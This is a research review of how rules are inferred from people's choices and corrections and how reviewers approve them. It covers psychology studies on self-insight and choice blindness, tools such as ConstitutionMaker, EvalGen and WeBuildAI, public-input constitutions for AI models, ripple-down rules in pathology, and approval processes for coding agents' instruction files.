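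Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2025) showed generated cases to people who had to decide on rules. Their system, described in *Botender*, lets members of an online community write plain-language instructions for a shared bot. A language model looks for wording that is ambiguous, too narrow or likely to have unwanted effects on the community. It then writes a message that might expose the problem, and members see how the bot would reply. For instance, two moderators who had agreed on an instruction about "inappropriate language" could discover from a borderline joke that they understood the phrase differently.

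Members must vote on at least one case before saving a change, and by default a change needs three votes in favour to take effect. In an online experiment, participants found the generated cases more useful than standard test cases for improving the bot and for revealing disagreements. Six communities then used the system for five days. Kuo and colleagues measured how useful people found the cases, but had no instructions known to be right or wrong. The results therefore support using generated cases to start a discussion, but don't show how many bad rules people would catch.

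Disagreement between models can also help find cases worth showing to reviewers. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports that scenarios on which models disagree often expose contradictions or vague wording in the principles written for them. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar search through real conversations, which traces each disagreement to a clause and drafts a correction for a person to review. The search uses models from different companies because models from one family may share a misreading. An assumption shared by all the models could still hide a problem. For example, if they all treated large refunds as risky, none would flag rule A.

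Models may also choose poor tests of their own guesses. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven language models a version of a psychology experiment from 1960. In the original, the researcher told people that 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. Many guessed something like "even numbers that go up by two" and tried only triples that fit their guess. The actual rule was that the numbers increase, so every such test got a "yes" and could not show that the guess was wrong.

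The models had the same tendency. One version of Qwen3-32B proposed about seven triples that fitted its guess for every one that didn't. Prompts that told models to try an opposite, or to track two complementary rules, raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% among the six models that reasoned at length before answering. The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, already succeeded 73% of the time and improved only to 78%, so newer models may need less prompting.

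A test case that fits a candidate rule can still refute it. Rule A requires a referral for a £450 refund to a customer of six years, so the manager's decision to pay it shows that A is wrong. When a system has several candidate rules, it should therefore ask for a case on which they disagree, rather than a case that breaks one of them. It can check the generated case by applying every candidate to it, several times if the rules are vague, and discard it if they all lead to the same decision. It would discard a large refund to a new account, since A, B, C and D all require a referral.

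## Studies of people judging rules drawn from their own choices

Unlike the students and programmers who judged rules with known answers, the refund manager made the corrections and may remember why. How much this helps depends on how well people know why they made their decisions. Psychologists were studying that question decades before language models began to draft rules.

### Stated weights and fitted weights

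Psychologists call the method that Hoffman and Goldberg used policy capturing. An expert judges a series of cases, and a regression finds the weights that bring a formula as close as possible to the judgments:

judgment = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

Each x is a feature of the case, such as the size of a refund, and each b is the weight that feature seems to carry. Researchers often have the expert judge invented cases in which the features vary separately, unlike in the refund log, where size and account age always vary together.

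They can also ask the expert how much each feature mattered, and compare the two sets of weights. Suppose the manager rates 60 invented requests by how much they need a review, then divides 100 points among three features:

| Feature | Manager's stated weight | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Age of account | 45 | 80 |
| Size of refund | 35 | 15 |
| Wording of request | 20 | 5 |

Real experts tend to show the same kind of mismatch. They spread their stated weights over more features than their decisions depend on, and they overstate the importance of minor ones. The manager in this example might well accept rule A, believing that size matters a lot, although it has little effect on the ratings.

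A mismatch can occur even when people have insight into their choices. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes the comparison as two attempts to recover a person's policy, one by statistics and one by asking the person. Either attempt can fail, because a weighted sum is a poor fit for a sharp limit such as "under 30 days", and few managers have practice in dividing 100 points among their reasons.

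People may find it easier to recognize their own judgment policy than to describe it. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, asked people to find their own fitted policy among those of others. Many could, which suggests that people know more about their policies than can be seen from the weights they state.

*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* describes a similar test in which 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own policies from descriptions of how they and their colleagues prescribed. They were no better at recognizing the policies they had stated themselves than the ones the researchers had fitted to their behaviour. A doctor's failure to recognize a fitted policy therefore doesn't show that the policy is wrong, since the doctor may not recognize their own description either.

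Approving a rule can also be harder than picking out one's own policy from among other people's. The manager could easily tell B from a colleague's habit of refunding anyone who is polite. But a system that infers rules from the manager's own log will propose A, C and D, which all resemble what the manager did.

### Defending a reversed opinion

People can also fail to notice that an opinion attributed to them is the opposite of the one they gave. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news. Participants then turned back to the first page, read three of the statements aloud and explained their ratings.

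The researchers had reversed two of the three statements. The originals were on a lightly glued slip of paper, which stuck to the back of the clipboard when participants turned the page, leaving the opposite statements showing. Someone who had agreed that the government should not be allowed to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should. The experimenter summed up the apparent opinion ("so you do agree that...") and asked for reasons.

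Participants corrected about 47% of the reversed statements, either on the spot or when the researchers later asked whether anything had seemed wrong. Most participants (69%) missed at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know the original ratings then judged transcripts of the explanations. They agreed unanimously that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

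People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better than others at noticing reversed statements. People were more likely to notice a reversal if they had rated that particular statement more extremely, but they still missed 31% of reversals when their rating was at either end of the scale.

People can fail to notice when an option they chose is swapped for one they rejected, which psychologists call choice blindness. In the first experiment on it, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then, in some trials, explained their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. They failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that researchers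 have replicated the effect in a variety of domains, and that people may come to like the rejected option more after the swap.

If the same thing happens with rules, later corrections could seem to confirm a mistake. A manager who approves rule A might start to worry about large refunds and override more of them, and the system would count those overrides as evidence for A.

Suppose the manager approved every right rule but also 53% of wrong ones, the rate at which Hall's participants let reversals through. Approval would then raise the probability that rule B is right only from 0.30 to 0.45. The manager might catch more wrong rules than this, because no magic trick is involved and the manager has to live with the result, or fewer, because A and B are much more alike than an opinion and its opposite.

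Hall and colleagues suggest that their results may partly reflect a healthy flexibility about hard questions, in which case some participants had no settled view for the reversal to contradict. Even so, participants' explanations would be poor evidence that a rule is right, because people gave fluent reasons for both sides. A system that begins "Your corrections show that you want large refunds reviewed" presents a view to the manager as their own, much as the experimenter did with participants. It would be safer to ask the manager to decide on a £450 refund to a long-standing customer before showing any rule.

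### Turning feedback on a chatbot into principles

Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues (2023) built ConstitutionMaker, a tool that helps people write principles for a chatbot while they talk to it. At each turn, the chatbot offers three possible answers. The user can praise, criticize or rewrite one, and a language model turns the feedback into a principle. For praise and criticism, the model suggests three reasons, and the user can pick one or write their own. The principle goes straight into the chatbot's instructions, where the user can edit it, so leaving it unchanged amounts to approval.

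The study had 14 participants, all professionals at a large technology company who had written prompts before. Each spent 20 minutes writing principles with the tool and 20 minutes with a simpler version, which showed one answer at a time and left them to write every principle themselves. They wrote the principles for two chatbots, one that planned holidays and one that planned meals.

Twelve of the 14 preferred the full tool. They rated it higher for producing principles that guided the chatbot effectively (5.79 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale) and found it less mentally demanding (3.0 against 5.21). They also wrote more principles per chatbot with it, an average of 6.78 against 4.42. The full tool differed from the simpler one in several ways, so these results don't show how much of the benefit came from turning feedback into principles and how much from seeing three answers.

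The 95 principles that people produced with the full tool came from four sources:

| Source | Principles | Reason picked from the model's suggestions | Reason written by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 40 | 37 | 3 |
| Criticism | 28 | 8 | 20 |
| Rewriting an answer | 13 | – | – |
| Writing the principle directly | 14 | – | – |

People usually had their own reasons for disliking an answer, but when they liked one, they nearly always chose a suggested reason. One participant disliked an answer about pizzerias without knowing why, and said the suggestions offered "at least one of many potential reasons". Suggestions help people who struggle to explain their reaction, but they also mean that the model may have supplied the reason as well as the rule. Because of choice blindness, people might not notice if the reason wasn't theirs.

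One approved principle made a holiday-planning chatbot worse. A participant liked the way the chatbot asked questions before making suggestions, and picked a reason that praised it for asking about the budget. The resulting principle was to ask about the budget before offering options. The chatbot then asked only about the budget and stopped asking the other questions the participant had liked. The principle described the praised answer accurately, but it focused on the budget question instead of the broader practice of asking questions first.

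With the simpler version, people more often made the opposite mistake and wrote principles too vague to change the chatbot's behavior. One participant wrote that the meal planner should be "cognizant" of the user's dietary preferences, but wanted it to ask about preferences and allergies before planning meals. Principles could also conflict. When another participant asked for at least ten recommendations and later for exactly one, the chatbot alternated between the two.

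In the study by Petridis and colleagues, the people who gave the feedback also reviewed the principles drawn from it. They could rewind a conversation to see how a principle changed the answers, which let them test it, but only on conversations they thought to try. The study measured what participants thought of the principles but did not count how many were wrong. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, also notes that Petridis and colleagues never tested the principles by training a model on them.

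### Criteria that change during grading

The holiday planner's user presumably knew what good questions looked like. In other cases, people work out what they want only as they see more outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed this with EvalGen, a tool for writing automatic checks of a language model's work (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024).

EvalGen suggests criteria in plain language, which the user can edit, delete or add to. It then writes several possible checks for each criterion, either as code or as instructions to another model. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen selects the check that best agrees with those marks, then shows the user how well that check does.

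Nine people who built products with language models tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The standard task was to check a model that listed up to three well-known people or organizations mentioned in each of 100 tweets. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised that the suggested criteria matched what they wanted. They were much less sure that the finished checks agreed with their grades, giving ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with an average of 3.8.

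Shankar and colleagues attribute much of this uncertainty to "criteria drift," in which grading outputs changes the criteria people use to grade them. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two at first rejected any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but later accepted lists in which most entries were proper nouns. One of these two also marked some outputs as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks. Consistency is sensible when labeling data, but it made those marks a poor guide to what the participant now wanted.

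Participants could also approve the same words and mean different things. They all wanted a rule against hashtags, but one meant that the model shouldn't list Nike at all if a tweet contained "#Nike", while another wanted Nike listed without the symbol. EvalGen gave both a check for the "#" character, which suited the second participant but not the first. The first had worked out exactly what they wanted only after grading several outputs.

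Criteria drift can be justified. A manager may have good reasons to decide, after a few weeks, that 14 days is a better limit for new accounts than 30. Shankar and colleagues compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they read more students' work. Teachers who do this properly regrade the earlier papers. A system that infers rules from corrections should likewise ask whether the first corrections still stand, or it will be fitting one rule to two different policies.

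The team also looked for errors in EvalGen's checks, in a test separate from the nine participants. Two researchers graded every output of two systems, one that extracted information from 84 conversations between doctors and patients and one that wrote descriptions of 100 products. They then chose criteria and gave EvalGen 16 of the graded outputs for each system. For comparison, they ran SPADE, a fully automatic method that received all the grades.

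| | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, EvalGen | 33% | 10% |
| Medical, SPADE | 33% | 10% |
| Products, EvalGen | 73% | 39% |
| Products, SPADE | 49% | 39% |

Having people choose the criteria clearly helped with the product descriptions, and EvalGen also needed fewer checks than SPADE. But the checks for medical outputs missed two thirds of the bad ones, even though the researchers had picked the criteria and knew the data well. The test doesn't show whether the criteria themselves were bad or the checks applied good criteria incorrectly. To find out, a user would have to look at the bad outputs that the checks missed.

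### A learned model against people's own rules

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked people to choose between a policy inferred from their decisions and one they had written themselves. The team worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity that matches surplus food from shops and other donors with organizations that can use it. Staff made the matches by hand, and 20% of the recipient organizations were getting 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would spread the food more fairly without sending volunteers on very long drives.

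The 23 initial participants included staff, volunteers, donors and people from recipient organizations. Each first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organizations should receive a donation, given details such as travel time, the local poverty rate and when each organization last received a donation. A program fitted a weighted sum to these choices, much as in policy capturing. In a second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules, such as more points for higher poverty. Thirteen then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain the fitted model.

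Fifteen people stayed to the end and compared the two models. Before the final session, the researchers asked them for 50 new choices to test both models on. The researchers showed the models as graphs labelled X and Y, so that participants wouldn't favour one method over the other. They then went through every new case on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. This procedure was unusually careful, and the cases on which the models disagreed served as discriminating cases, though the study didn't call them that.

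Ten people chose the model fitted to their choices, and five chose their own written rules. For the 14 people with complete results, the fitted models predicted 83% of the new choices on average, compared with 78% for the written rules. The fitted model was more accurate for ten people and the written rules for three, with one tie.

The result is moderately encouraging for inferred rules, but many participants had retrained the fitted model after writing their own rules, so it reflected their latest thinking. A written rule that they had revised just as recently might have done better.

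Four of the five people who chose their own rules over the fitted model felt that their rules weighed the factors better and left out irrelevant ones. In some cases, the model had learned a rule they disagreed with, such as steadily favouring larger organizations. While writing rules, another participant noticed that they had sometimes favoured small organizations and sometimes large ones, and decided that size shouldn't count at all.

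The fifth, who ran a shelter and food pantry, rejected a fitted model that predicted 90% of his new choices and kept his own rules, which predicted 76%. Lee and colleagues report that he didn't trust his case-by-case answers and thought that policy should come from principles. He may have been right. Reviewers are approving rules for future decisions, so they may reasonably reject a rule that accurately describes their past ones. For example, a manager who unknowingly overrides more refunds to customers with foreign names would be right to reject a rule that predicts those overrides perfectly.

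This also limits what the 50 test choices can show, because they test whether a model matches what a person does. Someone who thinks their own choices were biased wants a different test. Participants said judging individual cases felt emotional because it made them think of real organizations, while one called writing scores "robotic". Neither frame of mind is obviously better for setting a policy.

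For each donation, each participant's chosen model ranked the possible recipients, and a voting rule combined the rankings. Participants also weighed in on how to divide the voting power, on average giving 46% to the charity's staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. A member of staff then chose from the top 12 organizations. In a test on past donations, the combined algorithm distributed food more fairly than the human dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. This result supports the policy as a whole, but it doesn't show whether any one person approved the right model.

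### Public rankings, company approval

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, drew rules from the public's choices and had its own staff approve them, whereas in the studies so far, people approved rules drawn from their own choices. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 sensitive questions and explained their rankings. They did not read the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave.

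The researchers compared the rankings with the Spec by having a model rank the same answers according to the Spec's text. The model agreed with people about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

The team then used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposed changes. In the automatic method, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording for the Spec, and kept suggestions that brought the ranking model's judgments closer to the public's. In the other method, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher could pick up things the automatic method missed. For one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that people would want the model to respond to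 indirect signs of suicidal intent.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. The reviewers had relevant knowledge that the participants lacked. Someone ranking four answers to one political question has no reason to consider what would happen if millions of people used the permission implied by that ranking to produce propaganda.

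But the reviewers didn't know the participants' reasons firsthand, and nobody took the final proposals back to the participants. OpenAI acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what the participants meant, and that finding out would require asking them about both the proposed change and its effects. The automatic method did test its proposals, but only by checking whether a model given the new wording agreed more closely with the same public rankings. As with the refund log, a rule based on a coincidence could pass that test.

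Asking people about proposed rules is feasible. In February 2025, OpenAI described pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's later statement *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment as a way for the public to give feedback. A follow-up study could show participants a case where the old and new wording of a rule lead to different answers, and ask which they prefer.

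### Approving a drafted statement of values

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) left approval to the people whose values they wanted to describe. They recruited a representative sample of 500 Americans and gave them three deliberately divisive questions a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do.

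A chatbot interviewed each participant about what the model should consider when answering. If a participant replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked about a meaningful choice they had made and what they had paid attention to when making it. It then drafted a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. For the question about abortion, the items included whether the model could help the girl find more experienced people in her life and whether it could encourage her to make her own choice without pushing an agenda.

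The cards are more specific than words like "honesty". One person who values honesty may look at how strong the evidence is, another at how a listener could misunderstand them, and a third at whether they are being true to themselves. The method would give them different cards, so a reviewer who approves one has a clearer idea of what it covers.

Participants then compared pairs of cards and said which value was wiser for a given situation. Value A is wiser than value B, by the paper's definition, if a person who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B. This might be because A makes clear what was important about B, or balances B against something else. The comparisons form a network called a moral graph, in which each link records a situation, two values and which value people considered wiser.

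Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if other people hadn't voted their value the wisest. In the abortion example, values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had designated these women as experts.

Participants also said they came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them, but either a good interviewer or a persuasive one could have that effect. Hall's participants gave coherent accounts of views they had just denied, so feeling clearer doesn't show that the card is accurate. Researchers could check more directly by showing some people a card with one important item changed and counting how many notice, or by using each card to predict what its owner would say about a new question.

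Participants agreed that the cards described their values, but they did not approve rules for a model's behaviour. The team left training a model on the graph to later work, so how it would affect a model was still unknown.

### Voting on explicit statements

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked people to vote on rules directly instead of inferring the rules from choices or interviews. A roughly representative sample of 1,002 American adults used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers started with 21 statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each.

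After removing duplicates, nonsense and statements they considered unsuitable, the researchers had 275 left. They sorted voters into two groups with similar opinions, and scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

score = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with 86% support in both groups would pass with a score of 0.74. A statement with 98% support in one group and 40% in a second group half the size would score 0.39 and fail, even though 79% of all voters agreed with it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but this is only partly right because a majority in one group can't outvote strong opposition in the other.

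Huang and colleagues based the cut-off on Anthropic's own constitution, not on any fact about the voters. They wanted the public's constitution to contain the same number of distinct ideas, 95, because they thought this would make training more likely to work. They also merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to choose one response over another. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The researchers tried to change as little as possible, and several people checked the merging independently, but the participants had voted on the original statements, not the final constitution.

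Explicit voting removes the problem of the four refund rules, because nobody has to guess which feature of an answer people liked, but it doesn't settle what the approved words mean. Klingefjord and colleagues object that Polis found agreement on statements such as "The AI should always do the right thing", and that two people who vote for the same sentence may have different values in mind. Huang and colleagues also left the model to settle conflicts between principles, and they say that settling them will need much more human input in practice.

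They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. But the evaluations didn't directly measure whether the model followed the principles people had voted for, and *C3AI* notes that this question was still open in 2025.

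In the tests, the model trained on the public's constitution, which put more emphasis on impartiality, more readily explained the evidence that the moon landing was real. But it also seemed to decline political questions more often, which voters may not have expected. On a survey of political opinions, its answers matched those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the other model's. Huang and colleagues attributed this to the refusals. Some voters may have wanted balanced answers to political questions, and others no answers at all. They had voted before the model existed, so they couldn't compare its answers with what they had meant.

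## Deployed systems and case reports

Pathology laboratories have turned experts' corrections into rules since around 1990, so they have the longest record of using such systems in daily work. A laboratory often sends the doctor a comment explaining a patient's results, and in the 1980s an expert system in Sydney called Garvan ES1 began to write some of these comments. Compton, who maintained the system, reports in *Situated cognition and knowledge acquisition research* (2013) that over four years its rule base doubled in size and its accuracy rose from 96% to 99.7%. The work was frustrating because each new rule could interfere with older ones. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) describes Ripple Down Rules, the method that came out of that frustration.

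### How ripple-down rules work

Ripple-down rules are based on the idea that experts can't reliably explain how they reach a conclusion, but can justify one in a particular case. The system therefore waits until an expert rejects a conclusion, then prompts them to say what makes this case different from an earlier one, rather than to state a general policy.

Richards illustrates the method with a program that identifies animals. It has a rule that an animal that croaks is a frog, and it has stored the frog that prompted this rule. Somebody then enters a toad, which also croaks, and the correction goes like this:

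1. The program applies its rule and answers "frog".
2. The expert rejects the answer and enters "toad".
3. The program shows the stored frog next to the toad.
4. The expert picks a feature that the toad has and the frog lacks, such as short back legs.
5. The program adds an exception under the frog rule: if the animal croaks and has short back legs, it is a toad.
6. The program stores the toad, in case someone later needs to correct the new exception.

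The frog rule stays unchanged. In the pure form of the method, nobody deletes or rewrites a rule, so the expert only has to understand the two cases on the screen.

The shop's assistant could learn in the same way. Suppose it starts by paying every refund, and the manager's first correction produces rule A:

| Request | Assistant's decision | Manager's correction | What the system adds |
|---|---|---|---|
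| £300, five-day-old account | pay | refer | Refer refunds above £200 |
| £450, customer of six years | refer | pay | Exception: pay if the account is at least 30 days old |
| £60, week-old account | pay | refer | Refer refunds from accounts under 30 days old |

At the second correction, the system shows the manager the £300 refund beside the £450 one. The amounts differ, but nobody would approve a refund because it was larger, so the age of the account is the obvious choice. After the third correction, the combined rules produce the same decisions as B. The manager has recovered from a wrong first rule without having to recognize that it was wrong.

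This works only if the manager sees the mistakes. If nobody reviews the refunds the assistant pays, the £60 refund goes uncorrected and the rules stay wrong.

A later version of the method allows several conclusions about one case, so a new rule could affect many stored cases. The system shows the expert one of these at a time and asks for another distinguishing feature, until the rule no longer changes any conclusion that an expert has already settled. Compton, Preston and colleagues report in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* that experts usually reach a precise enough rule after seeing two or three stored cases. Every new rule is tested against the stored cases, which users cannot edit or delete, according to *Case lists*, a support page from Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells the method to laboratories as RippleDown.

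### Thousands of rules, a minute or two each

The first ripple-down system in routine use, PEIRS, ran at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* recounts that a trainee pathologist built about 2,000 rules for it. The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, about 100 of them with comments, and a pathologist checked the comments that PEIRS wrote. The system was abandoned because the hospital installed new software that couldn't exchange data with it.

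*Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* also reports that users of the commercial product have built more than 800 rule bases, the largest with about 16,000 rules, and that pathologists typically take a minute or two to add a rule. In one laboratory, a rule base grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Experts there spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and ten hours or less in each later year. The total is at most about 100 hours, or two minutes per rule, which is consistent with the typical time. Many of the numbers come from the company, in which Paul Compton, one of the method's inventors, discloses a small shareholding. But *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011), which uses the company's logs of user activity, likewise reports that experts go on adding rules for years and add them quickly, however large or old the rule base is.

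Error rates are harder to find than speeds. Compton and colleagues tested a system that warns the expert of a likely mistake whenever a case contains a value that hasn't occurred before with the same sequence of rules. When they rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand, the warnings caught every error, but about 40% of cases set off a needless warning. In larger tests with simulated experts, the warnings caught many errors but missed some.

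A laboratory eventually stops checking every report. The vendor's manual, PKS's *RippleDown Knowledge Builder Guide v8.0* (2017), requires an expert to approve the first report of each kind, after which the expert can let the system release identical ones automatically. The manual advises experts to keep reviewing a sample, since the system may release a report on a case that nobody had in mind when they approved the first one. Beamtree's *White Paper Auto Validation RippleDown BMT* (2023) reports that the system automatically released 85.4% of 7.5 million reports from 12 laboratories in 2011. The laboratories felt able to give up that much checking, but the figure doesn't measure how many of the unchecked reports were right.

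*Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* describes another laboratory system, which labels each new rule "Pending Verification". When the rule applies to a real report, the system displays a purple block prompting a member of staff to confirm whether the result is right. If it is, the rule moves to the next stage of testing. If not, the system prompts staff to delete the rule. This makes someone look at how the rule works on a real case, but rule A would pass the same check after one large refund from a new account.

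Ripple-down software can be used without building rules from corrections. A hospital in Valencia uses the RippleDown engine to screen for kidney disease, and its team designed all the decision logic in advance, according to *Implementation of a Laboratory-Integrated Clinical Decision Support System for CKD Screening*.

### Three million alerts at Vanderbilt

Hospitals collect implicit corrections on a larger scale when clinicians dismiss computer alerts. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* notes that clinicians override or ignore about 90% of alerts, often with good reason. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists duplicate messages, known exceptions, bad timing and justified clinical decisions among the possible reasons, and warns against treating overrides as a sign of fatigue or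 carelessness.

Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, looked for patterns in nearly three million alerts shown at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in 2019 and 2020, of which staff accepted 12.3%. The team trained models to predict each response from 2,689 features of the patient, user and setting, then extracted if-then rules that describe when users tend not to accept an alert. They turned each rule into a suggestion. For example, if clinicians rarely accept a breast-screening alert for patients in hospice care, the suggestion is to stop showing it for those patients.

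To pass the filter, a suggestion had to do well on seven measures. One estimates the probability that the true acceptance rate is very low. Suppose the breast-screening alert appears for 1,000 hospice patients and clinicians accept it 16 times. If every acceptance rate was equally likely beforehand, there is now a 78% probability that the true rate is 2% or less. For another measure, users had to have rejected more than 98% of the alerts in question.

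The filter left 1,727 suggestions, and Liu and colleagues classed 96 of them (5.6%) as helpful. Of these, 76 fully or partly matched changes that the hospital had already made, and clinicians endorsed the other 20 in interviews. The 5.6% isn't quite an approval rate, because nobody had to make a new decision about the 76 matches, and 425 of the 1,727 suggestions concerned alerts that the hospital had since retired. But it shows that experts can be unlikely to want a rule even when it fits more than 98% of the overrides it covers.

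The 96 helpful suggestions would have removed 278,807 alerts, or 9.3% of the total. The team estimated this from old records and did not test the suggestions in live use. Two alerts account for 92% of the reduction. One reminds staff to confirm that a patient in transit has reached their bed, and the other asks for decisions about the medicines a patient was taking at home. The remaining helpful suggestions would have barely changed the total, though they might matter to the staff who see the alerts they affect.

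The rejected suggestions are more informative about approval. One was to stop showing an urgent alert about suicidal patients to staff logged in under a particular psychiatric department. Clinicians replied that the department was irrelevant to whether the alert was appropriate, and that the staff might need retraining. Another would have silenced a reminder to record children's weight at a hospital where staff seldom acted on it, and a clinician again suggested that training might solve the problem. In both cases the pattern was real but the overrides were probably mistakes, so more override data would only have strengthened the pattern. A hospital committee also kept an alert about offering naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, at prescription refills. Its members had mixed opinions, but Tennessee law strongly encourages prescribing the drug, and the alert log doesn't record the law.

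A hospital that insists on approving every change will probably remove fewer alerts. In earlier work on medication alerts, the team had trained a model that could have suppressed 54% of them while hiding fewer than 1% of those that clinicians accepted. Liu and colleagues considered such a model too opaque and too hard to combine with the hospital's existing rules. The two projects covered different alerts, so the gap between 54% and 9.3% doesn't measure the effect of requiring readable rules.

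Another option is to ask people for their reasons. In a follow-up, *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) used a language model to summarize the comments clinicians type when they override an alert. A comment such as "already in hospice" would immediately distinguish a known exception from an oversight.

### Approval gates in products for AI agents

Companies and open-source projects now require similar approval for AI agents' rules. Nanonets holds every learned rule as a draft until someone approves it, but it sets part of the rule's scope automatically. If a user corrects a value that belongs to a group, such as one vendor's invoices, the software limits the rule to that vendor. This default is cautious, but the reviewer has to notice this automatic limit. If the reviewer misses it and all vendors write dates the same way, the team will have to teach the agent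 the same date rule for each one.

Rule Repository's *Correction-to-Rule Flywheel* describes a more automated process for creating coding rules. When a developer merges agent-written code, the software records any changes people made to it before the merge. Every morning, it groups similar corrections from the past 14 days. If a group has at least three corrections and the system's confidence in them is high enough, a language model drafts a rule, with a scope and a rationale, for a maintainer to approve with one click.

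The approved rule then runs in "shadow mode", in which it flags code without blocking it, and the software promotes it automatically once it proves accurate. Shadow mode would be a good test of rule A, which would raise a false alarm each time it flagged a large refund to an old customer and the manager approved it anyway. It would be a poor test of rule C, because that rule's fault is missing small refunds to new accounts, and a count of false alarms doesn't include missed refunds. Because promotion is automatic, the click that approved the rule, based on three corrections, could be the only decision a person ever makes about it.

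GitLab, which makes software for developers, requires a dedicated review of every change to the files that instruct AI agents in its main code repository. Its documentation explains that there is no gradual rollout, so a bad instruction immediately affects every contributor's sessions. Each week, a language model condenses the company's documentation into short rules and proposes updates. An AI reviewer checks them first. Once it has no outstanding objections, a person from the team that owns the documentation must compare the new rules with their source. If anyone changes a file after that person has approved it, the approval lapses.

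That last provision stops a reworded rule from inheriting an old approval. But GitLab's rules come from documentation rather than corrections, so its reviewers have an easier job. They check whether a rule matches a page people have already agreed on.

None of these three descriptions includes an approval rate, the time a review takes, or the number of rules that were approved and later withdrawn. The few figures from elsewhere vary widely. Experts found a use for 96 of Vanderbilt's 1,727 suggestions, whereas the medical experts in *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* judged six of seven learned rules reasonable and useful, though they thought some were slightly too general. The difference may reflect the candidates more than the reviewers, because the cancer system proposed only its seven best rules, while the Vanderbilt filter let through everything above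 a threshold. Neither project had a set of correct answers to compare with the experts' decisions, so these rates don't show how many decisions were right.

Many instruction files for agents get no attention after they are written, which is indirect evidence that people approve learned rules without reading them. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of such files had not been modified since they were added. The paper also lists tool-generated files that nobody reviewed among the most common problems in practice. Direct evidence would require logs of how long each draft stayed open before someone approved it.

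### Rules that nobody deletes

Instruction files tend to grow when teams maintain them. These files, with names like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, are the closest thing most programmers have to a list of learned rules. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study of 7,310 rules and a survey of 99 practitioners, who mostly changed their rules to correct an AI's errors, usually by adding a new prohibition. A typical set of instructions is still short enough to read. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found a median length of 818 words, but one project in ten had more than 3,000.

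*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the history of 1,867 public repositories. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime. Excluding mass rewrites, each saved change added a net 4.7 instructions on average. People rarely removed instructions individually, and about two thirds of the instructions that disappeared did so in rewrites that deleted at least three quarters of a file. After these rewrites, the files grew back faster than they had grown before.

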